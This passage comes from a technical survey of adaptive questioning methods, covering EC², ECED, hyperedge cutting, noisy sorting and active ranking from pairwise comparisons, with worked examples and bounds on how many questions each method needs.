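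The omission matters in the example with the swapped buttons. The control question leaves the probabilities of the 64 options unchanged, so EffECXtive gives it a score of zero. EC² gives it a high score only because each answer has probability 1/2, which reduces the uncut weight to a quarter. EffECXtive depends only on the class probabilities, so the theorem about such rules also applies to it. It would go through the options one by one, as information gain does, and the guarantee for EC² does not apply to it.

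Another approach is to draw edges between the original hypotheses and ignore the noise patterns. But *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that the learner may then be unable to cut every edge, even by running every test. Later work on persistent noise addresses this problem.

### Simulated choices between lotteries

Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive on a problem from economics: finding out which of four theories best describes how a person makes risky choices. Each query offered two lotteries with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10, and the person chose one. The theories were:

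- *expected value*, which ranks lotteries by their average payoff;
- *prospect theory*, in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people distort probabilities;
- *mean-variance-skewness*, which scores a lottery by its average, its spread and its asymmetry;
- *constant relative risk aversion*, in which extra money matters less the more a person has.

In the main simulation, each theory had fixed parameters. Golovin and colleagues drew the true theory 1,000 times and generated answers from the logistic model. They then measured how often each method identified the true theory after a given number of questions.

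EffECXtive did significantly better than information gain, which did better than choosing questions at random. GBS, value of information and *uncertainty sampling*, which asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, all did significantly worse than random.

The logistic model suggests why uncertainty sampling failed. If all four theories rate two lotteries equally, the answer is a coin toss, so it is as uncertain as possible but gives no evidence about which theory is correct. Value of information has a different weakness. Once one theory is well ahead, often no single answer can change the best guess, and every question then has a value of zero.

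EffECXtive lost its advantage over information gain when the parameters were uncertain too. In a simulation with 500 samples and three possible values for each parameter, both methods still beat random selection, but information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. Golovin and colleagues suggest that with a wider range of parameters, different theories may predict the same choices. That would violate the assumption that a full set of answers identifies the theory.

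These simulations provide little evidence about the guarantee, since they tested EffECXtive and not EC². The true theory was also always one of the four candidates, but real people may not follow any of them.

### Eleven people, 30 questions each

Golovin and colleagues then used EffECXtive to choose 30 questions for each of 11 people at Caltech, selecting each question while the person waited. To encourage honest answers, they picked one question at random afterwards and paid the person according to the outcome of the lottery that person had chosen in it.

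Expected value best described seven people, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. (The paper gives the first figure as 7 out of 10, but the four groups add up to 11.) Golovin and colleagues were not surprised that expected value fit so many, given the participants' strong quantitative skills. The person in the mean-variance-skewness group had made several choices near the end that violated *stochastic dominance*, meaning that they chose a lottery with worse chances of a high payoff, whatever payoff one counts as high.

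The study showed that the method was fast enough to use with real people and suggested that different people follow different theories. But the researchers did not know which theory described each person, so nobody could check the classifications. No comparison group answered questions chosen by another method, so the study could not show that EffECXtive needed fewer questions. Golovin and colleagues called the results preliminary and said strong claims about the theories would need a larger sample.

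A later study, *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), compared six theories of risky choice and again found that 30 choices were enough to classify most people reliably. Most people's choices fitted either expected value or one of two versions of prospect theory. People who know that their answers affect later questions might misreport their preferences to get more attractive lotteries. The theory of noisy answers leaves this out, but the study found little evidence that people did it.

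## How many comparisons a ranking or a utility function needs, 2011 onwards

Most guarantees for GBS and EC² are only relative to the best policy. For comparisons between options, researchers have also proved absolute bounds on the number of questions.

Counting gives the simplest absolute lower bound on the number of questions. Since q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, telling K possibilities apart takes at least log₂(K) questions in the worst case, and also on average if all are equally likely. There are n! ways to rank n items, and log₂(n!) grows like n · log₂(n). For 100 items, the bound is 525 questions. Binary insertion, which places each new item by binary search among those already sorted, never needs more than 573, so without further assumptions no method can improve on it by much in the worst case.

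### Ranking by distance to an ideal

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) reduced the number of comparisons needed by assuming that the items are points in d-dimensional space and that a person ranks them by their distance from an ideal point. The learner knows where the items are but not where the ideal point is. The points equally far from two items form a boundary, and comparing the items shows which side of it the ideal point is on. Together, these boundaries divide the space into cells, and every ideal point within a cell produces the same ranking.

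On a line, the boundaries are midpoints. Eight items have 28 of them, which cut the line into 29 intervals if no two midpoints coincide. In general the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d), so the counting bound falls from order n · log n to order d · log n:

| Assumption | Rankings of 8 items | Minimum questions | Rankings of 100 items | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | 29 | 5 | 4,951 | 13 |
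| Points in a plane | 351 | 9 | about 12 million | 24 |
| No structure | 40,320 | 16 | about 9 × 10^157 | 525 |

On a line, binary search over the midpoints achieves the minimum number of comparisons. In more dimensions, there may be no comparison that cuts the remaining cells in half, so Jamieson and Nowak put the items in random order and add them to the ranking one at a time. They ask for a comparison between the new item and an earlier one only if its boundary crosses the region where the ideal point can still be. Otherwise, the whole region lies on one side of the boundary, and the earlier answers already imply the result.

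Suppose three items lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10. If the person prefers the item at 0 to the item at 4, their ideal point is below 2. The boundaries for the other two pairs are at 5 and 7, so the learner can place the third item without asking another question.

Such savings become more common as the ranking grows. With k items ranked, there are on the order of k^(2d) cells, but a new boundary crosses only on the order of k^(2d−2) of them. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the learner has to ask about any one comparison with probability of order d/k². The new item has k comparisons with earlier items, so placing it takes on the order of d/k questions on average. Summed over all n items, the average total is of order d · log n.

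This bound limits the number of questions directly, rather than relative to the best policy, and it matches the counting bound up to a constant factor. The rule achieves it without a search for the most even split. In simulations with 100 random points in up to 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. The general theory of GBS gives a weaker guarantee here. With 12 million equally likely rankings, Adler and Heeringa's theorem guarantees only that GBS needs at most about 17 times as many questions as the best policy.

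Randomly chosen comparisons do far worse. They identify a cell only if they include the comparison that defines each of its sides, and every cell has at least d sides. For 100 items in a plane, a random selection must contain about 3,500 of the 4,950 comparisons for a 50% chance of identifying the ranking.

The number of comparisons the adaptive rule needs is of order d · log n only on average. Even in a plane, some arrangements of the items produce a cell with n − 1 sides. Crossing any one side reverses a single comparison, so if the ideal lies in that cell, every policy must ask all n − 1 of those comparisons.

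### Wrong answers

If a repeated question gets a fresh answer each time, the learner can repeat it and take the majority. With an error probability of p, this raises the average number of comparisons in Jamieson and Nowak's problem to order d · log²(n)/(1 − 2p)². The second logarithm appears because every majority vote has to be right. Nowak showed that GBS can avoid a similar increase under the conditions that let it finish in order log N questions when the answers contain no errors. The learner lowers the weight of each hypothesis that an answer contradicts, instead of repeating questions and discarding hypotheses.

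For sorting without any structure, Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact cost for large n. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently, the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient is close to

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))] · n · log₂(n),

where I(p) is the information in one answer, in bits. The first term is the cost of gathering enough information to specify a ranking. The second is the cost of checking every pair of neighbours in the finished ranking so thoroughly that not one is likely to be wrong. With 10% errors the two terms are 1.88 and 0.39, so sorting takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons as without errors. With 27% errors, the rate for neighbouring options in the row of eight with logistic noise, the factor is 7.7.

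When noise is persistent, so that repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, a wrong answer about two neighbours in the true order cannot be corrected. Both items compare the same way with every other item, so no other comparison gives evidence about their order. With 100 items and a 10% error rate, about ten of the 99 neighbouring pairs have wrong answers.

The learner can still get close to the true ranking. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, showed that order n · log n comparisons are enough to find the most likely ranking. With high probability, this ranking puts no item more than order log n places from its true position, and the displacements add up to order n. Later algorithms, such as RiffleSort in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025), are also designed to keep every item near its true position.

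For n items in d dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak use indirect votes instead of repeating questions. If item C lies between A and B, the answers "A before C" and "C before B" both support "A before B". Their method skips an item when it can't find enough votes to place it. Using on the order of d · log²(n) questions, it produces, with at least a constant probability, a ranking in which the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs is of order d · log(n)/n.

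The method was tested on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. It used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings conflicted with 31% of the judgments. Distances on the map conflicted with 23%, which means that much of the error came from the map.

All these results assume that a true order exists. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) drops that assumption. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the aim is a ranking of the n items that disagrees with the person's answers on as few of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs as possible. Quicksort, which splits the items around a randomly chosen one and then sorts each side, gets within a factor of 3 of the fewest possible disagreements using on the order of n log n questions. Ailon's method gets within a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε > 0, and the number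 of questions it uses is n times powers of log n and 1/ε.

When the best ranking disagrees with few of the answers, random sampling can't guarantee a ranking with at most 1 + ε times as many disagreements unless the learner asks about nearly every pair. With fewer questions, the sampling error is larger than the number of disagreements. Ailon's algorithm first divides the items into ordered blocks. Within the larger blocks, the answers are so inconsistent that any ranking must disagree with many of them, so a small sample is accurate enough. The order of the blocks settles comparisons between items in different blocks. The algorithm's guarantee bounds the number of questions directly, and the factor 1 + ε compares the result with the best ranking, not with the best policy.

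### Options that are nearly tied

People's error rates vary, and near-ties take the most repetitions to settle. Suppose one option wins 73% of repeated comparisons with another. By a standard calculation, about 28 repetitions are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that a majority vote is right. If the option wins only 55% of the time, the same guarantee takes about 600. The number is proportional to the inverse square of the win rate's distance from 50%.

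*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) extended this to whole rankings. It scores each item by its probability of beating another item chosen at random. In each round, the algorithm compares every undecided item with a random opponent and updates a confidence interval for its score. To find the top k items, it accepts or rejects an item as soon as its interval is clearly above or below the cut-off, and asks no further questions to score it.

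The total number of comparisons is on the order of the sum of 1/gap² over all items, up to logarithmic factors. An item's gap is the distance between its score and the nearest score on the other side of the cut-off. This bound is absolute, but it depends on gaps that the learner doesn't know beforehand. Heckel and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form for every reliable algorithm, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1.

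Adaptive questioning helps because most items are far from the cut-off and need few comparisons. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, an item j places from the cut-off needs on the order of n²/j² comparisons, and the total over all items is on the order of n². A method that chooses pairs at random needs on the order of n³, because it compares items far from the cut-off as often as those closest to it.

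Under the same condition on win probabilities, assuming the logistic model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. The model can help much more when answers are almost certain, because sorting methods then find the top item with order n · log n comparisons, while the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs order n² · log n. In simulations, methods designed for the logistic model often failed when some win probabilities departed from it.

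### Searching for one target

A person looking for a particular photograph in a database may be unable to describe it but able to say which of two photographs is closer to it. *Comparison-Based Learning with Rank Nets* (Karbasi, Ioannidis and Massoulié, 2012) studies this kind of search. The learner has a prior over targets and knows, for each possible target, the order of the other objects by distance from it, but not the distances.

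The bound cited for GBS is a factor of H_max + 1 relative to the best policy. H_max is the maximum entropy of the prior, log(1/p_min), where p_min is the prior probability of the rarest target. This factor comes from the flawed coverage theorem, but the factor Dasgupta proved is of the same order.

The *rank net* method has an outright bound that depends on the Shannon entropy H instead. In the earlier problem with 100 coloured pairs, the maximum entropy is 101 bits, but the Shannon entropy is only 2.5 bits.

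A rank net is a set of well-spaced objects that covers the region still under consideration. The learner finds the member of the net closest to the target, keeps only a ball around that member, and builds a finer net inside the ball. Each ball either holds at most half of the previous region's probability or contains a single object. Finding a target whose probability is μ therefore takes about log₂(1/μ) rounds, which averages to the entropy H over all targets.

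The cost of each round depends on the *doubling constant* c, the largest factor by which a ball's probability can grow when its radius doubles. Nets can have up to 4c⁶ members, so the expected number of comparisons is at most

4c⁶ · (1 + H).

No policy can do better than order c · H comparisons. For a fixed c, rank nets are therefore within a constant factor of the best policy, but that factor can be very large. In the row of eight, c is 3 and H is 3 bits, so the upper bound for rank nets is 11,664 comparisons, although three are enough.

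GBS asked few questions in simulations by Karbasi and colleagues, and the main practical advantage of rank nets is speed. Before each question, GBS has to check every pair of objects against every remaining target, whereas the learner can build rank nets in advance. If each answer may be wrong independently of the others, the learner repeats each comparison, which increases the number of comparisons by roughly a factor of log log(1/μ) for a target with probability μ.

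### Learning the weights of a utility function

A *linear* utility function is a weighted sum of an option's features. Learning it means finding the weights, and each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two. Suppose there are two features, with weights w and 1 − w. If one option is better by a on the first feature and the other is better by b on the second, the person prefers the first option exactly when w is above b/(a + b). The learner can choose a and b to put this threshold anywhere, so it can find w by binary search.

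Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, do the same for m features, one dimension at a time. Without errors, they find the weights to within a distance ε using order m · log(√m/ε) questions. If every cut is exact and every dimension starts with a width of 1, five features and a precision of 0.01 take 28 questions. (Volume removal, a greedy rule for learning reward functions, also chooses comparisons that cut the weight space.)

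This outright bound is close to the minimum. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) count well-separated weight vectors to show that any method needs at least order d · log(1/ε) comparisons for d features. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same kind of argument to people who accept or reject lotteries over m outcomes. If utilities are multiples of ε, learning which lotteries each of n people would accept takes at least n(m − 2) · log₂(1/ε) answers in the worst case. With five outcomes and steps of 0.1, that is at least about ten answers per person.

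The freedom to choose the options is essential. Ge and colleagues point out that if one option in every pair is better on all features, the person always picks it, and no amount of such data reveals the weights.

A learner who only wants the best option may not need to learn the weights. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the best of N options under an unknown linear utility with order k · log k · log N comparisons, where k is the *conic dimension*. The learner again uses implied answers, sorting a sample of options and discarding every other option that must be worse given the sorted order. The conic dimension limits how large a sample this takes. If the options are sets of items chosen from n, the method needs order n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, even with 2^n possible sets. This bound is also absolute,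 but it counts only comparisons, and the computation may take exponential time.

Zilberstein and colleagues adapted this method to learn weights with at most on the order of d² · log²(1/ε) questions, up to a further logarithmic factor. They use it after a *cutting-plane* method, whose questions cut through the centre of the remaining weight space. The cutting-plane method works well in practice but has no advance bound on the number of questions, so the learner can only measure afterwards how much of the weight space remains. In a study of what people want from a heart transplant system, the combined method needed about 40 questions per participant.

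Linearity makes such numbers possible. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if the only assumption is that more of each feature is never worse, just finding the best outcome for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Noisy rewards

When answers are noisy, the number of questions grows faster with the required precision. As the cuts get closer to the true weights, the two options in each comparison become almost equally good, and the answer becomes nearly random. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take the majority answer. With logistic noise and utilities between 0 and 1, the number of repetitions grows like m/ε², so the number of questions no longer grows like log(1/ε), as it does without errors. For five features and a precision of 0.01, the number of repetitions is of order 640,000.

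Predicting which option a person prefers can be much easier than finding exact weights. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a fixed collection of pairs, such as pairs of answers from a language model. The learner must predict the preferred option in every pair, assuming logistic noise and a linear reward. The main term in their outright bound, ρ*, has the same role as 1/gap² in Heckel and colleagues' bound. Each pair has a ratio, which is the variance of the estimated reward difference divided by the square of the true difference. ρ* is the largest of these ratios when the learner divides its questions among the pairs to make that largest ratio as small as possible.

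Ignoring logarithmic factors, this term is close to a lower bound for any reliable method. It is at most 1.2 times that lower bound if no reward difference is above 2, and at most 7.1 times if differences reach 4. The rest of the algorithm's bound is much looser. With ten features, the algorithm's formula requires more than 100,000 comparisons for the warm-up stage alone.

Zhao and Jun therefore also propose a simple greedy rule, which picks the pair whose confidence interval must shrink the most before it excludes a tie. They compare it with a rule that picks the pair with the widest interval, in an example with d separate features where one reward difference is a small ε and the others are 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² comparisons, and the widest-interval rule needs d/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, these come to 110 and 1,000, ignoring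 constants. The greedy rule has no such guarantee beyond this example.

An answer can also be nearly random because the person is barely attending to the question. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), attention multiplies the reward difference before the logistic noise applies. For small differences, the information in an answer grows with the square of attention, so a comparison made with a tenth of the attention gives about a hundredth of the information. Unless attention stays above some minimum, no fixed number of answers can guarantee that the learner identifies the better option.

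## Overlapping decisions and persistent noise, 2014 onwards

EC² puts each hypothesis in exactly one class, which limits its use when several decisions suit the same person equally well and the classes overlap. It also cuts an edge only when an answer rules out a hypothesis, so it is less suited to noisy answers that may only make a hypothesis less likely.

### When several decisions are acceptable

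Suppose the learner has to recommend an option from the row of eight, and the person accepts anything within one step of their ideal. Option 2 then works for ideals 1, 2 and 3, option 3 works for ideals 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The learner can open with "3 or 4?" and recommend option 2 if the answer is "3". If the answer is "4", the learner asks "6 or 7?" and recommends option 5 if the answer is "6" or option 7 if it is "7". This takes 1.6 questions on average, compared with three to identify the ideal.

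*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) calls the general problem *decision region determination*. A decision region is the set of hypotheses for which one decision is acceptable. The learner asks questions until all the remaining hypotheses lie in a single region, and tries to ask as few as possible. If no regions overlap, this is the problem that EC² solves.

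A learner could still use EC² by assigning each hypothesis to only one of its regions, but it might then ask unnecessary questions. For example, if ideals 1 and 3 are assigned to "recommend 2" and ideal 2 to "recommend 1", the learner has to distinguish ideal 2 from ideals 1 and 3, even though option 2 would suit all three.

Drawing edges only between hypotheses that have no acceptable decision in common can make the learner stop too early. Suppose a guest is allergic to exactly one of nuts, fish and milk, and the host can cook three meals, each containing a different one of these. No meal is safe for all three allergies, but for any two of them one meal is safe, so there are no edges and the learner would stop at once.

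### Hyperedge cutting

Javdani and colleagues solved this with *hyperedges*, which can join more than two hypotheses. Their algorithm, hyperedge cutting, first groups the hypotheses that have the same acceptable decisions. It then draws a hyperedge for every selection of k groups that no single region contains. The weight of a hyperedge is the product of its groups' probabilities, and the greedy learner picks the query expected to remove the most weight.

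In the allergy example, k is 3 and the only hyperedge joins nuts, fish and milk, with a weight of 1/27. Asking "Is it nuts?" removes this hyperedge whatever the answer. A selection may include the same group more than once, so hyperedges of size 3 can also represent a conflict between two groups. For instance, if no meal were safe for both nuts and fish, there would be a hyperedge for nuts, nuts and fish.

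The size k has to be large enough to catch every such conflict. It is always safe to take one more than the largest number of acceptable decisions that any hypothesis has. If no region contains that many groups, one more than the largest number of groups in a region is enough. Javdani and colleagues proved that with this k, the learner has cut every hyperedge exactly when one region contains all the remaining hypotheses. They also proved that the weight removed is adaptive submodular, and concluded that the algorithm's expected cost is at most

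k · ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the lowest possible. This conclusion relies on the coverage theorem with the flawed proof. The repaired theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues applies here too. The total weight is at most 1, and any hyperedge still uncut weighs at least p_min^k, so the factor becomes 4 · (1 + k · ln(1/p_min)). With k = 2, this is the repaired bound for EC².

Overlap also makes the computation slower. With G groups, there can be on the order of G^k selections to check. Javdani and colleagues reduce the work by computing the total weight of all selections with a formula, then subtracting the weight of those that fit inside a region. They find these selections by extending smaller ones, because groups can share a region only if every subset of them does. This helps when few regions overlap, but the worst case is still of order G^k.

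They tested the algorithm on 1,682 films, which they placed in a ten-dimensional space using ratings from 943 people. The learner had to find a category containing a target film, and each film belonged to its nearest few categories. Simulated users compared two films at a time and always chose the one closer to the target. With eight categories and each film in two of them, hyperedge cutting needed 6.7 questions on average. EC² needed 8.0 and GBS 8.5, even when both stopped as soon as one category contained all the remaining films. Greedy value of information needed 10.3.

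When each film belonged to four of the 12 categories, hyperedge cutting needed 5.3 questions and EC² needed 6.4. But the running time rose from 0.026 seconds with one category per film to 2.5 seconds with three and almost two minutes with four.

In a second test, a simulated robot had to push a button whose position was known only roughly. It could touch the object to narrow down the possibilities before choosing one of 50 pushes. Greedy value of information did about as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because two or three touches were usually enough, which left little to gain from planning.

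### A cheaper objective

In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) introduced DiRECt, an algorithm that replaces the hyperedges with ordinary EC² problems, one for each decision. In each problem, the hypotheses for which that decision is acceptable form one class, and the others form classes according to which decisions suit them. Once the learner has cut every edge in any one of these problems, all the remaining hypotheses have an acceptable decision in common.

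If fᵢ is the share of the edge weight cut in problem i, the greedy learner maximizes

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ),

which reaches 1 as soon as any fᵢ does. Combining adaptive submodular functions in this way does not always give another one, so Chen and colleagues had to prove it separately for EC² objectives.

Decisions whose regions don't overlap can share a single EC² problem. In the row of eight, for example, the regions for options 1, 4 and 7 have no ideal in common, so three problems are enough for all eight options. In general, the number of problems needed, r, is at most one more than the largest number of other regions that any one region overlaps.

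| | Hyperedge cutting | DiRECt |
|---|---|---|
| Published factor | k · ln(1/p_min) + 1 | 2r · ln(1/p_min) + 1 |
| Factor from the repaired theorem | 4 · (1 + k · ln(1/p_min)) | 4 · (1 + 2r · ln(1/p_min)) |
| Work to compute the objective | up to order G^k | order r · N for N hypotheses |

In the row of eight, k is 4 and 2r is 6, so DiRECt has the weaker guarantee, but it is faster. When Chen and colleagues repeated the film test with five categories per film, hyperedge cutting failed to choose a single question within an hour. DiRECt was much faster and needed fewer questions than every other method except hyperedge cutting.

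Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a real conservation problem, with eight explanations for the breeding failure of a population of whooping cranes and seven strategies for helping the birds. The researchers allowed at most one wrong test result. DiRECt and hyperedge cutting did about equally well, and both clearly beat greedy value of information.

Chen and colleagues define the regions by a tolerance ε instead of a list of acceptable decisions. A decision's region contains every full list of answers for which the decision's expected value is within ε of the best. A learner who stops inside one region loses at most ε compared with someone who asked every question.

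### Why plain discounting rewards noise

DiRECt handles errors as EC² does, by making a copy of each hypothesis for every noise pattern. If at most two of 30 answers can be wrong, each hypothesis has 466 copies. DiRECt doesn't have to list them, because their remaining total probability depends only on how many answers so far contradict the hypothesis. This approach works only if the number of errors has a known limit.

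Chen, Hassani and Krause addressed the case without such a limit in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. The obvious extension of EC² keeps the edges between the original hypotheses. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. Edges then lose weight gradually, and the greedy learner picks the test with the largest expected loss of edge weight.

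Their counterexample has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two call for one decision and the third for another, so there are two edges, with weights 0.08 and 0.16. One test is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the hypotheses. Both ends of each edge lose half their probability, so each edge keeps only a quarter of its weight, and the total falls by 0.18. The other test reveals without error whether the first hypothesis is true. A "yes" has probability 0.2 and removes all 0.24 of the weight, while a "no" removes 0.08. The expected loss is

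0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.112,

so the learner prefers the coin flip.

The same calculation shows that making the useful test less reliable raises its score:

| Error rate of the test | Score with plain discounting | Score with ECED |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 25% | 0.163 | 0.103 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.180 | 0 |

Any unpredictable answer shrinks the probabilities, whether or not it is informative about the hypotheses. Rescaling them to add up to 1 after each answer would correctly give a coin flip a score of zero, but it would also give zero to some valuable tests, such as the control question in the example with the swapped buttons.

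### Equivalence-class edge discounting

The last column of the table comes from *equivalence-class edge discounting* (ECED), the rule that Chen, Hassani and Krause proposed. It compares the answer received with the answer that each hypothesis made most likely. For a hypothesis h and an answer x, the likelihood ratio is

λ(h, x) = P(x | h) / (the probability of the most likely answer under h).

If x is the answer that h predicts, λ is 1 and h loses nothing. If a test is wrong 25% of the time and x contradicts h, λ is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If the test is a fair coin flip, both answers are equally likely under every hypothesis, so λ is always 1 and the test gets no credit.

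A lopsided coin would still get some. If a test says "yes" 90% of the time whichever hypothesis is true, a "no" has a ratio of 1/9 for all of them. ECED therefore subtracts an offset based on the largest ratio that any hypothesis has for that answer. The score of an answer x is the sum, over all edges between hypotheses h and h′ in different classes, of

w(h, h′) · [(1 − λ(h, x) · λ(h′, x)) − (1 − λ_max(x)²)],

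where w is the current edge weight. For any test that is unrelated to the hypotheses, the two parts cancel. ECED picks the test with the highest expected score. After the answer arrives, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as usual, so it differs from plain discounting only in how it selects tests. Without noise, it is the same as EC².

### What the ECED theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that each test has two possible answers and that errors on different tests are independent. Each test must also have the same error rate under every hypothesis. The learner wants an expected probability of a wrong decision below δ. With n hypotheses, ECED achieves this within a number of tests of order

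(k / c) · [log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ)]²,

where c is the smallest value of (1 − 2 × error rate)² for any test. With an error rate of 27%, dividing by c multiplies the bound by 4.7.

The number k is the worst-case number of tests needed by the best policy that meets a stricter error target than δ, of order δ/(log n · log(1/δ))². With the constants in the proof, 128 hypotheses and δ = 10%, ECED is compared with a policy that is wrong less than once in five million times. If k is 12, the squared logarithms alone come to about 20,000.

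Under persistent noise, there may be no policy with that accuracy. In the row of eight with logistic noise, even all seven answers leave far more doubt than that accuracy allows, so the theorem gives no bound. The theorem is more informative when there are many different tests whose errors can average out.

The proof has to connect ECED's score with the probability of a wrong decision, which is not adaptive submodular. Chen, Hassani and Krause do this with an intermediate measure of uncertainty that combines the entropy of the classes with a similar term for the edges. If this measure is small, so is the error probability. They show that, apart from a small correction, each ECED test lowers the measure by at least a constant times c times the largest EC² gain available in an error-free version of the current problem.

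Since the EC² objective is adaptive submodular, that largest gain is at least 1/k of what the best policy would gain with all k tests. ECED therefore closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap with each test, as in the proof of the 63% theorem. Converting between the intermediate measure and the error probability introduces logarithmic factors and requires the comparison policy to be more accurate. The proof uses only the inequality for a single greedy step, so the error in the coverage theorem does not affect it.

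### Tests on lotteries and preferences

Chen, Hassani and Krause first tested ECED on simulated choices between lotteries. The learner had to identify which of six theories of risky choice generated the answers, choosing from about 16,000 possible questions. Over 1,000 trials, ECED and plain discounting had similar error rates. A method that tried to identify each theory's exact parameters did much worse because it used questions to distinguish between versions of the same theory. The answers followed the logistic model, in which a question's error rate depends on the hypothesis, so the theorem does not strictly cover this test.

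The second test was a preference task with pairwise comparisons and 20 possible values of the target. In 1,000 trials at a fairly high noise level, ECED had a lower error rate than every other method throughout, including information gain and value of information. Plain discounting did poorly, possibly because the noise led it to choose uninformative comparisons, as in the coin-flip example. ECED found the target with about 12 comparisons when the answers were almost free of errors, but it needed many more when there was more noise.

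On two classification datasets, ECED also did about as well as standard methods at choosing which examples to label. Its gain over plain discounting therefore seems to depend on the problem, and the clearest evidence of a gain comes from the noisy preference task.

### When information gain is enough

Greedy information gain failed in the example with the swapped buttons because the answers depend on each other even when the option is known. The state of the buttons affects several answers at once.

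If the answers are independent once the target is known, this kind of failure cannot occur. The information that a set of answers gives about the target is then the entropy of the answers minus the sum of the entropies due to noise in each one. The entropy of the answers has diminishing returns and the noise term is additive, so the information gain of a fixed set is submodular. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, used submodularity to select a fixed set of observations whose information is at least a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the maximum, for any ε > 0, with high confidence.

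This is not enough for a learner who adapts to the answers, because a particular answer can still raise the information gain of a later question, as in the row of five. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that the greedy policy is still near-optimal for some problems with persistent noise. The guarantee depends on a separability condition, which limits how much the noise can blur the difference between answers. The paper also gives examples where separability is too low and the greedy policy fails to pick informative questions.

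Whether answers are independent depends on what the learner wants to know. A patient's test results may be independent given the disease but not given the best treatment, because several diseases can call for the same treatment. In the row of eight with independent errors, the answers are independent given the ideal, but not given only whether the ideal lies in the left or the right half. Information gain suits the task of finding the ideal, while finding only its half calls for a rule such as ECED.

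For error-free questions, information gain often does much better than its worst case. If the learner can always find a yes-or-no question whose less likely answer has a probability of at least 40%, each question gains at least 0.97 bits. No yes-or-no question can gain more than 1 bit, so the greedy learner needs at most 1.03 times as many questions on average as the best policy. If the less likely answer may have a probability as low as 10%, the factor is still only 2.1.

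### Repeated questions and deep networks

If the noise is not persistent, the learner can build an error-free decision tree and repeat each of its questions. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that this turns a tree with C questions on average into one with order C · log C · log log C. With equal priors, Li and colleagues combined this with their sharper bound for GBS, which divides by the logarithm of the best tree's cost. This division cancels the factor of log C, so the noisy learner needs at most order log n · log log n times as many questions as the best error-free tree, compared with order log² n · log log n before. The result does not cover persistent noise, so it does not replace the ECED theorem.

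*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adapted ECED to neural networks, where each hypothesis is one setting of the network's weights. There are too many settings to list, so the algorithm samples pairs of networks from an approximate posterior. These samples can cluster around networks of mediocre accuracy, and choosing queries by information gain may then waste labels on telling those networks apart.

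The algorithm counts a pair only if the two networks disagree on more than a threshold share of the unlabelled examples. It scores an example by the expected value of 1 − λλ′ over the pairs that count, without the offset. The threshold falls as the network's error rate falls, so the learner separates very different networks first and similar ones later. Sorting the networks into explicit classes worked less well, since two nearly identical networks could fall into different classes.

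Retraining a large network after every label would take too long, so the learner requests labels in batches. It builds small batches one example at a time, choosing each for its value in combination with those already in the batch. For large batches, it clusters promising examples and takes one from each cluster. Zhang and colleagues reported strong results on several benchmark datasets. The ECED theorem assumes fixed classes, known probabilities and a new choice after every label, so it does not cover this method.

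## Fixed questionnaires compared with adaptive questioning, 2008 onwards

Most of the guarantees so far concern learners who see each answer before choosing the next question. With a postal questionnaire, the learner has to choose every question in advance, but the questionnaire is simpler to design and people can answer it in one sitting. The *adaptivity gap* measures how much the learner loses by choosing the questions in advance. For a fixed budget, it is the expected value of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best fixed set of questions. For a fixed target, it is the expected cost of the best fixed plan divided by that of the best adaptive policy. Theorists usually report the largest gap that any problem of a given kind can have.

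### The two gaps in a row of options

In the row of eight, the adaptive tree identifies the ideal in three questions, but a fixed questionnaire needs all seven, because each pair of neighbours needs its own question. Only "4 or 5?", for example, can distinguish an ideal of 4 from an ideal of 5. With n options, the adaptive tree needs log₂(n) questions and the questionnaire needs n − 1, so 1,024 options take 10 adaptive questions or 1,023 fixed ones.

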